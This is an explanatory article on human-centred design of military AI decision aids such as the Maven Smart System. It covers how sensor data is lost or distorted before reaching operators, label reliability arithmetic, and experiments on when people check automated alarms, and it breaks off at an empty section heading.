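# Human-centred design of military AI decision aids and human access to sensor data

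## Military decision aids and human-centred design

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives a person information or advice for a decision the person still makes. Many newer aids use machine learning to interpret images, radar, sonar and other sensor data before anyone looks at them, so the person often receives a conclusion about the data. Human-centred design means designing the system around its users' tasks, abilities and limits, and testing it with them repeatedly.

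An operator in a headquarters may see a box labelled "military vehicle" on a digital map, placed there by software that detected an object in drone video. The operator can pass the box on as a possible target or open the video and check. Checking takes perhaps half a minute, and there are other boxes to review. The video might show an armoured personnel carrier, a farm lorry with a tarpaulin over its load, or an object too blurred to identify. Whether the operator checks depends partly on the operator and partly on whether someone decided, years earlier, to put the video one click away, three menus away or on a different network.

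*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on a report it commissioned, covers the same systems under the name "decision support systems". They could inform decisions such as whom or what to attack, and whom to detain and for how long.

A decision aid differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. At a 2023 summit panel summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished the two by whether the software is connected to the physical means of carrying out a decision. If it is, the process can continue to the use of force. A decision aid has no such connection, so its output has no physical effect unless a person acts on it.

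The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives two examples of what a decision aid might produce. The first classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The second predicts with 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, treats it as a threat and proposes striking it with long-range artillery. An operator who doubts that proposal has to separate the classification, the judgement of hostility, the judgement of threat and the choice of weapon, which the system presented as one item. The ICRC worries that merging these steps leaves the person able only to approve or refuse, as a "rubber stamp". Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made a similar point to the panel in Woodcock. When a system only detects objects in satellite images, he said, people further along can still catch its errors, but when it selects actions they have far less opportunity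 to do so.

### The Maven Smart System

The main current example of a military AI decision aid is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by applying machine learning to drone video. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, which is a reason for caution about its praise of the product.

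Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, and puts them on a single map. Analysts previously gathered such material from several disconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal.

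Computer-vision models search the imagery and video for objects, and the user's screen shows a yellow box around each potential target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches its effects through the same interface. A recommendation algorithm can rank the weapons.

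Large language models add another layer of software between analysts and sensor data. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and mapping, said that these models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and pick out patterns over time. The resulting text is based on boxes that software drew on video, and the analyst reading it may never have opened that video.

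The boxes and the map they appear on also come from different organisations. From 2022 the NGA produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that oversight of the platform move to the digital office. That office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, which is the subject of *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). An operator who wants to know why a box is wrong may therefore have to ask people who had no part in building the map.

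Maven is designed to let its users see the imagery. The yellow boxes appear on live video and satellite feeds, and users can switch between sensor types within the platform. CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for validating the AI's labels, that Maven makes this quick and straightforward, and that it speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. The evidence CSIS gives for this last claim concerns speed and staff numbers. It doesn't report how often the labels were wrong or how many wrong labels the human reviewers caught.

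Use of Maven has grown quickly. The NGA's director said in May 2025 that it had more than 20,000 active users (Vincent, 2025). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January. He linked the growth to the war with Iran, in which US forces used Maven for targeting. Every US combatant command has the system. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

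Allies are also buying Maven. NATO has its own version, and Ukraine uses Maven to help intercept Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland signed a contract in November 2026. The five-year deal costs about $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

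Only some of the 100,000 users in Mazol's figure judge yellow boxes, as in the opening example, and the official figure does not count them separately. The Marines now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application, and the Pentagon has extended the system to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* sets out. Someone checking munitions stocks therefore counts as a user, as does someone deciding whether a lorry is a missile launcher.

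### What human-centred design involves

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes human-centred design as making technology work for people instead of making people work around the technology. The international standard ISO 9241-210, which applies to all interactive systems, sets out a cycle of four activities for doing this. For the box on the map, they would run roughly as follows.

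1. Understand the context of use. The design team finds out who the operators are, what they must decide, with what equipment and under what pressure. Dstl's researchers did this by watching intelligence experts work with both old systems and new AI tools, and by talking to people at every level. Time matters a great deal here. Klonowska remarked in Woodcock that having one hour, three hours or five to decide changes what kind of interaction with the system is possible at all.
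2. Specify the user requirements. These have to be concrete enough to fail. "The operator has access to video" is too weak. "The operator can tell a covered lorry from an armoured vehicle in the time available, and can record that the video does not settle it" is something a team can test.
3. Produce a design. The box might open a short clip, or carry a still image, or show which sensor produced it and when.
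4. Evaluate the design with users. Operators work through a set of boxes, some of them wrong, and the team counts how many wrong ones they catch, how many right ones they reject and how long they take.

The team then redoes whatever work the results show to be faulty. If operators never open the clip because it covers the map, the team needs to change the design. If the reason is that they have only eight seconds per box, the team misunderstood the context, and a better clip will not help. This work has to continue after the system enters service, because an enemy can make the training data obsolete by changing vehicles, routes or camouflage.

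Decision aids are hard to evaluate in military work. Dstl tried structured experiments, with measures that ranged from speed and correctness to heart rate and self-reported trust, and found them less helpful than it had hoped. Analysts rarely learn what would have happened had they decided otherwise, and few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, so the samples may be too small for statistical analysis. These problems are serious, but they matter less for identifying objects in sensor footage than for intelligence analysis as a whole. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have an answer that someone can check, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Whether a stored clip shows an armoured vehicle is usually a puzzle, so a team can establish the answer beforehand and score people against it.

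Much of the policy debate is limited to requiring a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve before anything happens. This requirement does not specify what the person can see, how long they have, or whether anyone has checked that they notice mistakes. An operator with "approve" and "reject" buttons but no video still counts as being in the loop. Klonowska criticises the related phrase "meaningful human control" for reducing the matter to whether control exists, and for assuming a human judgement independent of the machine's influence. The ICRC wants designs that let users compare an output with another source of information, take account of the system's weaknesses and have time to deliberate. Human-centred design adds a way to test whether a particular display achieves any of this with the people who will use it.

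Human-centred design does not guarantee that the operator gets the video. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how soldiers and machines work together, warned the panel in Woodcock that a system can supply so much information that the user has no time to consider it. If tests show that operators under time pressure do worse with the video than without it, the design team would have to remove it or give the checking to somebody with more time.

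### Labels, renderings and misplaced trust

A label, such as "military vehicle", is the category that a machine assigns to something it has detected. In a machine-learning system, the label means roughly that the object resembles training examples with the same label. This technical category does not establish whether anyone may lawfully attack the object, a point Neil Davison of the ICRC made to the panel using the example of software that detects the shape of a tank.

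A sensor rendering is an image, video, sound or trace made from sensor data, before a machine interprets what it shows. Examples include a drone clip and the sound of a sonar return in a headset. Direct perception here means that a person sees or hears the rendering and not only a machine's description of it. One reason to want it comes from research on how experts decide under pressure. Dstl points to fire-fighters and surgeons, who recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and imagine how a response would play out. A two-word label from a machine gives someone who decides this way very little to recognise.

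People can rely on an automated output too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on the output more than its accuracy warrants. The operator may overlook a vehicle because the software drew no box around it, or may forward an incorrect box without checking it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an output that should have been followed, as an operator might do for weeks after the software makes one embarrassing mistake.

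Suppose that 90 of every 100 boxes the software labels "military vehicle" are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes. An operator who distrusts the software and discards 20 at random will, on average, discard 18 good boxes and accept 8 bad ones, making 26 mistakes. If every mistake does equal harm, overruling the software helps only when more than half of the discarded boxes are wrong. In war, mistakes seldom do equal harm. If wrongly accepting a box does four times the harm of wrongly discarding one, overruling the software helps when more than a fifth of the discarded boxes are wrong. Video is useful to the operator to the extent that it helps identify the bad boxes, which has to be tested by experiment.

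The video is also processed. A digital camera adjusts colour and contrast, compression discards detail, an infrared display turns heat into shades of grey, and a radar screen plots returns that software has already filtered. Somebody also chose where to point the sensor. No display shows raw data, so nobody can meet a demand that operators see "the raw data".

Decision aids differ in how much they interpret sensor data before a person sees it, and in whether that person can undo the interpretation. An operator can switch off a yellow box on live video and look at the pixels underneath. A fused track, meaning one displayed object that a system has built from several sensor reports, can be separated into those reports if the system has kept them. But if a drone sent only a label and coordinates over a low-bandwidth radio link, or if the video has been overwritten, nobody can go back to the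 original data. Sometimes a clip survives on a server where an analyst can search it the next day, but an operator who has to decide immediately cannot use it to check the interpretation.

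## What is lost between the sensor and the screen

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario in which a submarine on patrol raises a camera above the water and scans the horizon. One of the vessels in the picture is a whaling boat with a harpoon on its bow. The officer at the screen has to decide whether it is a warship that may be about to attack or a civilian boat to keep clear of. The submarine and its displays are invented, and HENSOLDT has an interest in making them look good because it sells such equipment. But the team ran a real classifier on a real photograph of a whaling boat, so the result shows what one recent model did with an object missing from its list of classes.

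A contact, something a sensor has picked up but nobody has yet identified, passes through several steps before it reaches the officer as advice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A decision aid leaves action implementation to people, but it may automate information analysis almost completely. The officer then chooses freely, but based on the software's description of the situation.

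### From the light to the advice

Information acquisition begins with the signal, here the light that reaches the lens. The camera records nothing behind the boat's hull, no detail much finer than one pixel and nothing that happens while it points elsewhere. Haze and spray can blur the rest. The officer can see that a picture is hazy, but not what the haze hides. Arthur Holland Michel, in the report the ICRC commissioned, warns against treating an object's absence from the data as evidence that it is absent from the scene when the sensor could not have detected it.

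The camera's electronics turn the signal into a sensor rendering, in this case a panoramic picture. Some measured differences disappear because a screen often shows fewer shades than the sensor recorded. If an infrared camera distinguishes 16,384 levels and the screen has 256 greys, each grey represents 64 levels on average, and a warm engine may appear the same grey as the hull around it. An officer who suspects this can adjust the contrast if the system has kept the original measurements.

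Software may then enhance the picture. Ordinary noise reduction averages neighbouring pixels or successive frames, which suppresses random speckle but can also erase a thin object such as a cable. Super-resolution, which enlarges a picture with a trained model, can add false detail. Suppose the whaling boat's bow covers 8 by 8 pixels and the model enlarges it to 64 by 64. The new picture has 4,096 pixels, but the camera measured only 64. The model fills in the missing detail with whatever usually accompanied such a blur in its training images. If those images were mostly of warships, the harpoon may come out as a sharp image of a gun. The officer could not tell from the enhanced picture that the gun was invented, because it would look as real as the rest of the boat, whereas the original picture shows only a few grey blocks there.

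Information analysis starts with detection. In the design by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, one neural network finds and cuts out the man-made objects in the panorama, and another classifies the cut-outs. The classifier therefore receives little of the surrounding scene, such as a fishing fleet near the boat. The detector may also miss a vessel or draw a box round the crest of a wave. The officer can notice either mistake because the display keeps the whole panorama in view above the selected vessel, but this check requires the whole panorama to reach the display. Holland Michel, in the ICRC report, describes remote sensors that save radio bandwidth by transmitting only the portions of a feed that a target detector marks as relevant. If such a detector misses a vessel, the image of it stays on the sensor, and nobody at the receiving end can look for it.

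The next step replaces the cut-out with the name of a ship class and a percentage score. The classifier could choose from only 20 classes, those with the most examples in a database of the world's warships. It gave 28% to "training ship", which the white paper treats as more or less civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. If the scores add up to 100%, as they normally do in such a classifier, the other 18 classes shared the remaining 52%. None of the 20 classes was correct, so the 28% was not the probability that the boat was a training ship.

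In the scenario, the system handles this well by warning the officer that it cannot settle the question and offering heatmaps that show which parts of the photograph drove each score. The software makes the heatmaps by repeatedly covering random parts of the photograph and recording how the classifier's scores change. The military score depended mainly on the harpoon, and the civilian score on the rigging. The heatmap directs the officer to the bow, but the officer identifies the harpoon by zooming in on the photograph itself. "Training ship, 28%" alone would have given the officer no way to reach the right answer.

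An earlier sonar scan in the scenario had also found three vessels, so a system could link each sonar contact to a boat in the picture and show each pair as one symbol, called a fused track. The symbol may leave out each report's time and margin of error. If two boats are close together, the software may merge them, or attach a sonar contact to the wrong boat and show one boat's label with the other's course. The officer can find such a mistake only by opening the track and comparing the reports.

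Holland Michel points out in the ICRC report that fusing inaccurate sources can also increase the total uncertainty. Showing the result as a single neat symbol makes it look more certain instead. He notes that early in the Iraq war, US forces often located targets by coordinates that were accurate only to within a radius of 100 metres. A circle of that size covers about three hectares but can appear as a dot on a map.

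The recommendation belongs to decision selection. The system applies rules to the vessel's label and to its range, course and speed. The boat is close and approaching, so the system applies a collision rule if it is a fishing boat and predicts an attack if it is a warship. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB show both predictions side by side, and the officer recognises the harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the boat's way. If the system had instead taken the higher score and displayed one recommended action, the officer would not have seen the alternative prediction or how close the two scores were. An officer reading "prepare to engage" could judge whether that was a sensible response to an attacking warship, but nothing on the screen would suggest that the supposed gun was a harpoon.

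### What processing can and cannot add

Each step can lose information about the boat, and later processing of the output alone cannot restore it. Information theory has an exact version of this rule, the data-processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, such as whether the boat is military. Let X be the sensor data and Z the output of some processing. If Z depends on W only through X, then

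I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X).

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. In words, processing the data can preserve or reduce the information they contain about the boat, but cannot increase it.

Software often draws on other knowledge as well, such as a database. With K for that knowledge, the limit becomes

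I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X, K).

A system might correctly identify a blur as a whaling boat by using harbour records of the boats that sailed that morning. The extra information would have come from the records and not from the camera, so an officer who took the label as an independent check on those records would be comparing them with themselves. Super-resolution also adds built-in knowledge of what ships generally look like, and displays it as though the camera had measured it.

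The inequality has a serious limitation as a guide to display design, because it assumes an observer who extracts everything the data contain. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explicitly states the rule for a perfectly rational observer, which people are not. A sonar recording may contain the steady tone of a ship's pump, too faint for an operator to hear above the noise. If software plots the recording as frequency against time, the tone can appear as a visible line. The plot contains no more information about the ship than the recording did, but the operator can now use it. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introductory text, likewise notes that processing can reduce the effect of noise, improve a visualisation or make a calculation feasible, though it cannot replace missing data.

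*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalises this objection by defining a measure of information that depends on what the observer is able to compute. By that measure, computation can create information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea by measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Data can contain structure that an observer cannot extract. Pseudorandom numbers, for example, come from a short program, but an observer who cannot work out that program in the time available sees only noise.

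Processing can greatly improve the accuracy of even a good classifier. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) proved that no processing improves the accuracy of an ideal classifier, which knows the exact statistics of each class. Real classifiers have to estimate those statistics from examples. In their model, each image is a list of numbers, and the images in a class scatter around a centre. The classifier estimates the centres of two classes from examples and assigns each new image to the nearer one. With few examples, the estimate of each number is slightly off, and these errors add up. Reducing each image to fewer numbers, while keeping the distance between the two centres the same, removes much of this error.

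Their formula shows how much processing can help a classifier trained on few examples. With images of 1,000 numbers each, two class centres four standard deviations apart, and ten training examples per class, the classifier gets about 30% of new images wrong. If suitable processing first reduces each image to 100 numbers, it gets about 10% wrong. An ideal classifier would get 2.3% wrong with or without the processing. With 10,000 examples per class, the ordinary classifier comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the ideal without the processing. The proof concerns machines, not people, but an officer who has seen three whaling boats in a career is in a somewhat similar position to the classifier with ten examples.

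So a label can improve an officer's decision even though it contains less information about the boat than the picture does. This is a good reason to provide labels but a weaker reason to remove pictures, because a label and a picture together contain at least as much information as the label alone. The case for removing the picture has to depend on the time and attention an officer needs to look at it, and on the mistakes people make when they do.

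### Two misleading numbers

Converting a score into a label is a simple form of processing, and the information it loses is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that 55% of the contacts it scores at 0.55 are military, and likewise for every other score. The display labels anything above 0.5 "military". Of 200 contacts with that label, 100 scored 0.55 and 100 scored 0.98.

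On average, 55 of the weaker group and 98 of the stronger group are military, so the label is right for 153 of the 200 contacts, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 76.5%. That figure is correct for the 200 as a group but not for any single contact, since each has either a 55% or a 98% chance of being military. Of the 47 wrong labels, 45 belong to contacts that scored 0.55. An operator who sees the scores therefore knows where nearly all the mistakes are, while one who sees only 200 identical labels has no reason to check one before another.

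The data-processing inequality applies here too. An operator who sees the scores has, on average, 0.57 bits of uncertainty left about each contact, compared with 0.79 bits for an operator who sees only the labels. A designer can recover the lost 0.22 bits by displaying the scores, if the software has stored them.

Fusion can produce the opposite fault, a number that overstates certainty. Suppose a report identifies a vessel as hostile, and such a report is four times as likely if the vessel is hostile as if it is not. This is a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule updates the odds by multiplying them by that ratio, so even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

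A second report with the same ratio then arrives through another headquarters. If it comes from an independent observation, the software should multiply the odds by that ratio again, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the other headquarters only reformatted the original report and passed it on, it would have done so whether or not the vessel was hostile. Its message therefore adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 80%. Software that treats the two messages as independent displays 94%, and a third copy would raise the figure to 98.5%.

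An operator who trusts the 94% expects about 6 wrong identifications in every 100 such tracks, but there will be about 20. If the rules for engagement required 90% confidence, the track would meet the requirement only because the same report was counted twice. Tracking specialists call this double counting "data incest". Avoiding it requires provenance, a record of the sensors, times and processing steps that produced an output. Without that record, an operator who opens the track sees two messages from two headquarters that appear to agree.

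Most dependence is less obvious than a forwarded message. Two classifiers may examine the same photograph of the whaling boat and both mistake the harpoon for a gun. Their agreement is some evidence, because one might have caught the other's error, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between a camera and a sonar. The right probability would usually lie between 80% and 94%, depending on how often the two classifiers make the same mistakes, which somebody has to measure.

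### How vision models fail

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, points out that vision software labels an object only if its digital library includes that object, under a category such as "building", "vehicle" or "person". The whaling boat was not in such a library.

A label can also be correct and still omit the fact that matters. Holland Michel, in the ICRC report, gives the example of a system that correctly detects an enemy soldier who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, surrender or capture. Attacking that soldier would be illegal. More training on pictures of soldiers would make the label "soldier" more reliable but wouldn't solve this problem, because the system has no category for surrender. A person watching the video might see raised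 hands. The ICRC's own commentary raises a similar problem with people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers.

Sometimes the sensor limits which labels the software can assign. In another invented scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, an aircraft watches several square kilometres around a military camp. Objects appear so small in the imagery that the software has to find them by their movement and can classify them only coarsely, mostly by estimated size. The software detects a group of moving people approaching the camp and gives similar confidence to "playing" and "running", with "digging" somewhat lower but still quite possible. The officer points a close-up camera at the group and sees children playing. This new data from a better-placed sensor helped more than the original picture would have, since the original contained too little detail for either the software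 or the officer.

Newer models that combine images with text can write free-text descriptions of images instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so one of them might well have described the boat as a whaler. But the rest of the system may still rely on a fixed list. If the threat rules accept only "civilian" or "military", something still has to convert the description into one of those two words.

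Changed conditions cause a different kind of failure. According to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, the best models often outperform people on specific image tasks when new images closely match the training data, but performance can fall quickly when the two differ greatly. They offer this as a general observation and don't measure how far performance falls for any military system. Snow, smoke or an unusual camera angle could each produce such a mismatch. Confidence scores also become unreliable, because calibration holds only in conditions like those in which it was checked. In fog, labels with a score of 0.98 might be right only 80% of the time. The label doesn't show that there is fog, but an operator watching the video can see it.

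Overall accuracy can also hide very poor performance on part of the population. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite research on facial recognition that found misidentification rates up to hundreds of times higher for some groups than for others. A commander who knew only the average would greatly underestimate the risk to people in the groups misidentified most often.

A model also does not reliably give low scores to things that were absent from its training data. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB treat the whaling boat's low scores as a sign that their system can recognise its own uncertainty. They chose the photograph to illustrate an ambiguous case, so it cannot show how often the system would do this. A classifier with a fixed list of classes divides its score among them, whatever the picture shows. A different whaling boat, with a larger harpoon and less rigging, might have scored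 90% as a patrol boat. There would then have been no reason to display a warning, and the officer might never have zoomed in.

In war, some errors also result from deliberate deception. Changes to an image's colour values that are too slight for a person to notice can completely change a model's answer. Altering physical objects can have a similar effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mention small stickers on stop signs that caused self-driving cars to misidentify the signs. A person would see a stop sign with stickers on it. Access to the picture is an effective check against such attacks because they exploit a weakness that the human eye doesn't share.

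Decoys are harder to detect by comparing the label with the picture. A dummy vehicle alters the signal before any processing begins, so even an accurate picture appears to show a vehicle and matches the label "vehicle." Exposing the decoy takes a different kind of evidence, such as engine heat or fresh tracks in the mud. A second drone with the same kind of camera would add little, because a good dummy looks like a vehicle in both pictures.

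## How operators decide whether to check an AI output

An operator whose screen shows a new box labelled "military vehicle" can comply by passing the box on as a possible target, ignore it, or cross-check it by opening the drone video or other evidence before deciding. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe this choice as having two stages. People first judge whether the alarm is likely enough to be right, or to be wrong, that they can comply with it or ignore it without checking. They make the effort to check only if they are too unsure to do either. An operator with a label-only display, which leaves out the sensor rendering, cannot check and can only go by how often such labels have been right before.

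### How often a label is right

That frequency is the label's positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms).

It depends on three quantities. The hit rate H is the share of real targets that the software labels as targets. The false-alarm rate F is the share of other objects that it labels as targets by mistake. The base rate b is the share of all objects that are real targets. In these terms,

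PPV = H × b / (H × b + F × (1 − b)).

Suppose the software has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and one object in 200 is a real target. Of 20,000 objects, 100 are targets, and the software labels 95 of them. It also mistakenly labels 398 of the other 19,900 objects. The operator sees 493 labelled objects, of which 95 are targets, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 19%.

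Four boxes in five are wrong, even though the software is rarely wrong about any one object, because it processes far more harmless objects than targets. The same software has a PPV of 84% where one object in ten is a target, and 98% on a set of test photographs, half of which show targets. A developer can therefore truthfully report a PPV of 98% even though most of the boxes an operator sees are wrong.

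The software also missed five targets. They are among the 19,507 objects without a box, about one in every 3,900, so an operator would have to inspect thousands of harmless objects to find each one.

### What a second look adds

Now suppose a person inspects the image behind each box, recognising 90% of real targets and mistaking 10% of other objects for targets. Suppose also that the person's errors and the software's are independent given the truth, so that, for example, the person is no more likely to mistake a harmless object for a target when the software has wrongly boxed it. On average, the person then confirms 85.5 of the 95 correct boxes and 39.8 of the 398 wrong ones. About 68% of the confirmed boxes (85.5 of 125.3) are therefore correct.

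The person makes false alarms five times as often as the software but still raises the PPV from 19% to 68%, because the image contains evidence that the label does not. The person also wrongly rejects 9 or 10 real targets. If an operator sees only the labels and has no other evidence, on average 19% of the boxes they approve will be right, whichever ones they choose.

If a wrong acceptance is again four times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the operator should accept only boxes that are more than 80% likely to be right. A box that the person has confirmed is only 68% likely to be right, so the operator should still reject it, and the check doesn't change the decision. If a further check with the same error rates also confirmed the box, and it too were independent, the likelihood would rise to 95%. A second person watching the same clip would probably not be independent enough to do this.

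Decoys remove the gain because they break the assumption of independence. Suppose all 398 false alarms are dummy vehicles that look real to the operator. The operator confirms 90% of them, about 358, along with the same 85.5 real targets, and a joint "yes" is again right only 19% of the time. If half of the false alarms are such dummies, the figure is 30%. The operator gets no warning, because the operator and the software now agree far more often than before.

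When a person reads the software's label before looking, their errors can also come to depend on the software's errors. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, studied people looking for aircraft on conflicting courses in an air traffic control task. People with a decision aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. An error rate measured on people working alone is therefore probably too low for someone who has just read "military vehicle". If reading the label raised the person's hit rate from 90% to 95% but their false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, a "yes" from both the software and the person would be right only 43% of the time.

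### Four experiments on cross-checking

In four laboratory experiments with 256 students, Manzey and colleagues tested how people choose between complying, ignoring and checking. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected about six containers of the finished product a minute, and showed a green light for a good container or a red light for a faulty one. Participants had five seconds to pass each container or send it for rework. Between these decisions, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and 2 points for each right decision about a container, and lost 2 points for each wrong decision. The points determined part of their pay.

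Every group used an alarm system that caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, ranging from 5% to 81%, which produced positive predictive values (PPVs) of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms.

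In one experiment, 56 students had no way of checking an alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, the group whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while the groups whose alarms were right 70% and 90% of the time responded to almost all of them. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were right, 16 of the 35 participants ignored at least nine alarms in ten, an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, and three responded to every one.

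Responding to only some of the alarms was a poor strategy, because the participants had no way to tell which ones were true. In the 0.3 group, those who did this responded to 47% of alarms on average. Responding to 47% at random gives the right decision about 51% of the time, while ignoring every alarm gives it 70% of the time. But ignoring every alarm would be a bad policy in a real plant, because it lets through every faulty container the system caught. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend giving people binding orders to respond to every alarm when they cannot check the alarms and a miss would be dangerous. That rule suits a warning whose worst consequence is a wasted inspection, but it would be reckless for a label that might lead to a strike.

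In the next experiment, 80 students could open a heat image of the container that always showed whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. Very few participants now ignored alarms. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, although Manzey and colleagues had expected the most checks at 0.5, where an alarm is least certain, and few at 0.1 or 0.9. A PPV of 0.9 was the only one at which participants complied directly more often than they checked. There, only four or five of the 16 participants complied directly with nearly every alarm, while the others complied directly with 23% to 82% of alarms and checked most of the rest.

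Participants made fewer mistakes about unreliable alarms than about fairly reliable ones. They decided correctly on 98% of alarms in the group with a PPV of 0.1 and 95% in the 0.3 group, but on only 82% in the 0.7 group and 87% in the 0.9 group. This is probably because people with unreliable alarms checked almost every time, while people with fairly reliable ones often acted without checking. An alarm with a PPV of 0.1 is as uncertain as one with a PPV of 0.9, since a person can guess right nine times in ten with either. But participants accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container and not a 10% chance of passing a faulty one, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points.

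Checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, participants completed about 61 correct orders per block, compared with about 75 for the students who had no way to check. At a PPV of 0.1, checking probably lowered scores slightly. A block contained only about four correct alarms, so catching them instead of ignoring them added about 16 points, while completing 14 fewer orders took away about 21. At a PPV of 0.5, with about 26 correct alarms per block, checking was easily worth the time.

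The remaining two experiments, with 60 students each, made checking harder. In one, participants had to inspect the pressure as well as the temperature, so a check took about 14 seconds. In the other, the check stayed short, but participants had the third task of exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The table shows what participants did most often when an alarm went off.

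| Condition | PPV 0.1 | PPV 0.3 | PPV 0.5 | PPV 0.7 | PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-second check | Check | Check | Check | Check | Comply |
| 14-second check | Check | Check | Check | Check | Comply |
| 8-second check, extra task | Ignore | Check | Check | Comply | Comply |

The longer check reduced checking slightly in all groups but left the pattern the same, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. The extra task had a much larger effect. In the 0.1 group, three of the 12 participants ignored over 90% of alarms, so the cry-wolf effect returned even though the data were still available.

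The extra task also made people less suspicious of green lights. With the short check and no extra task, participants checked none of the green lights when 98% of them were correct and about 40% when 93% were correct. With the extra task, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct. A busy operator may likewise see no reason to search video in which the software has drawn no boxes.

In these experiments, workload mattered more than the length of the check, but the longer check added only six seconds. A clip on a different network may take minutes to reach, and the experiments don't show that people would wait that long. The setting also favoured checking because participants knew how reliable their alarms were and the heat image always gave the right answer, whereas drone video may show only a blur. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people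 will do it.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, used a task closer to inspecting images. They showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second, while software indicated whether it contained a 3. Participants could spend 2 points to see the same picture for three more seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so the second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Some participants were told that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. With the version of the software prone to false alarms, people who thought they were looking for cancer took many more second looks, although the points were the same. With the other two versions, the description of the task made little difference.

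Participants in both studies worried more about missing something than about raising a false alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer found that people looked again more often after "no target" than after "target", and the students at the chemical plant checked far more readily at a PPV of 0.1 than at 0.9. This tendency is sensible when a miss means an undetected tumour or a faulty product, but it would be worrying in an operator who is more willing to search for an overlooked vehicle than to check whether the one the AI has marked is a farm lorry. Neither experiment can show whether military operators share this tendency, because neither gave participants reason to think that a false alarm could kill someone.

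### Graded alarms

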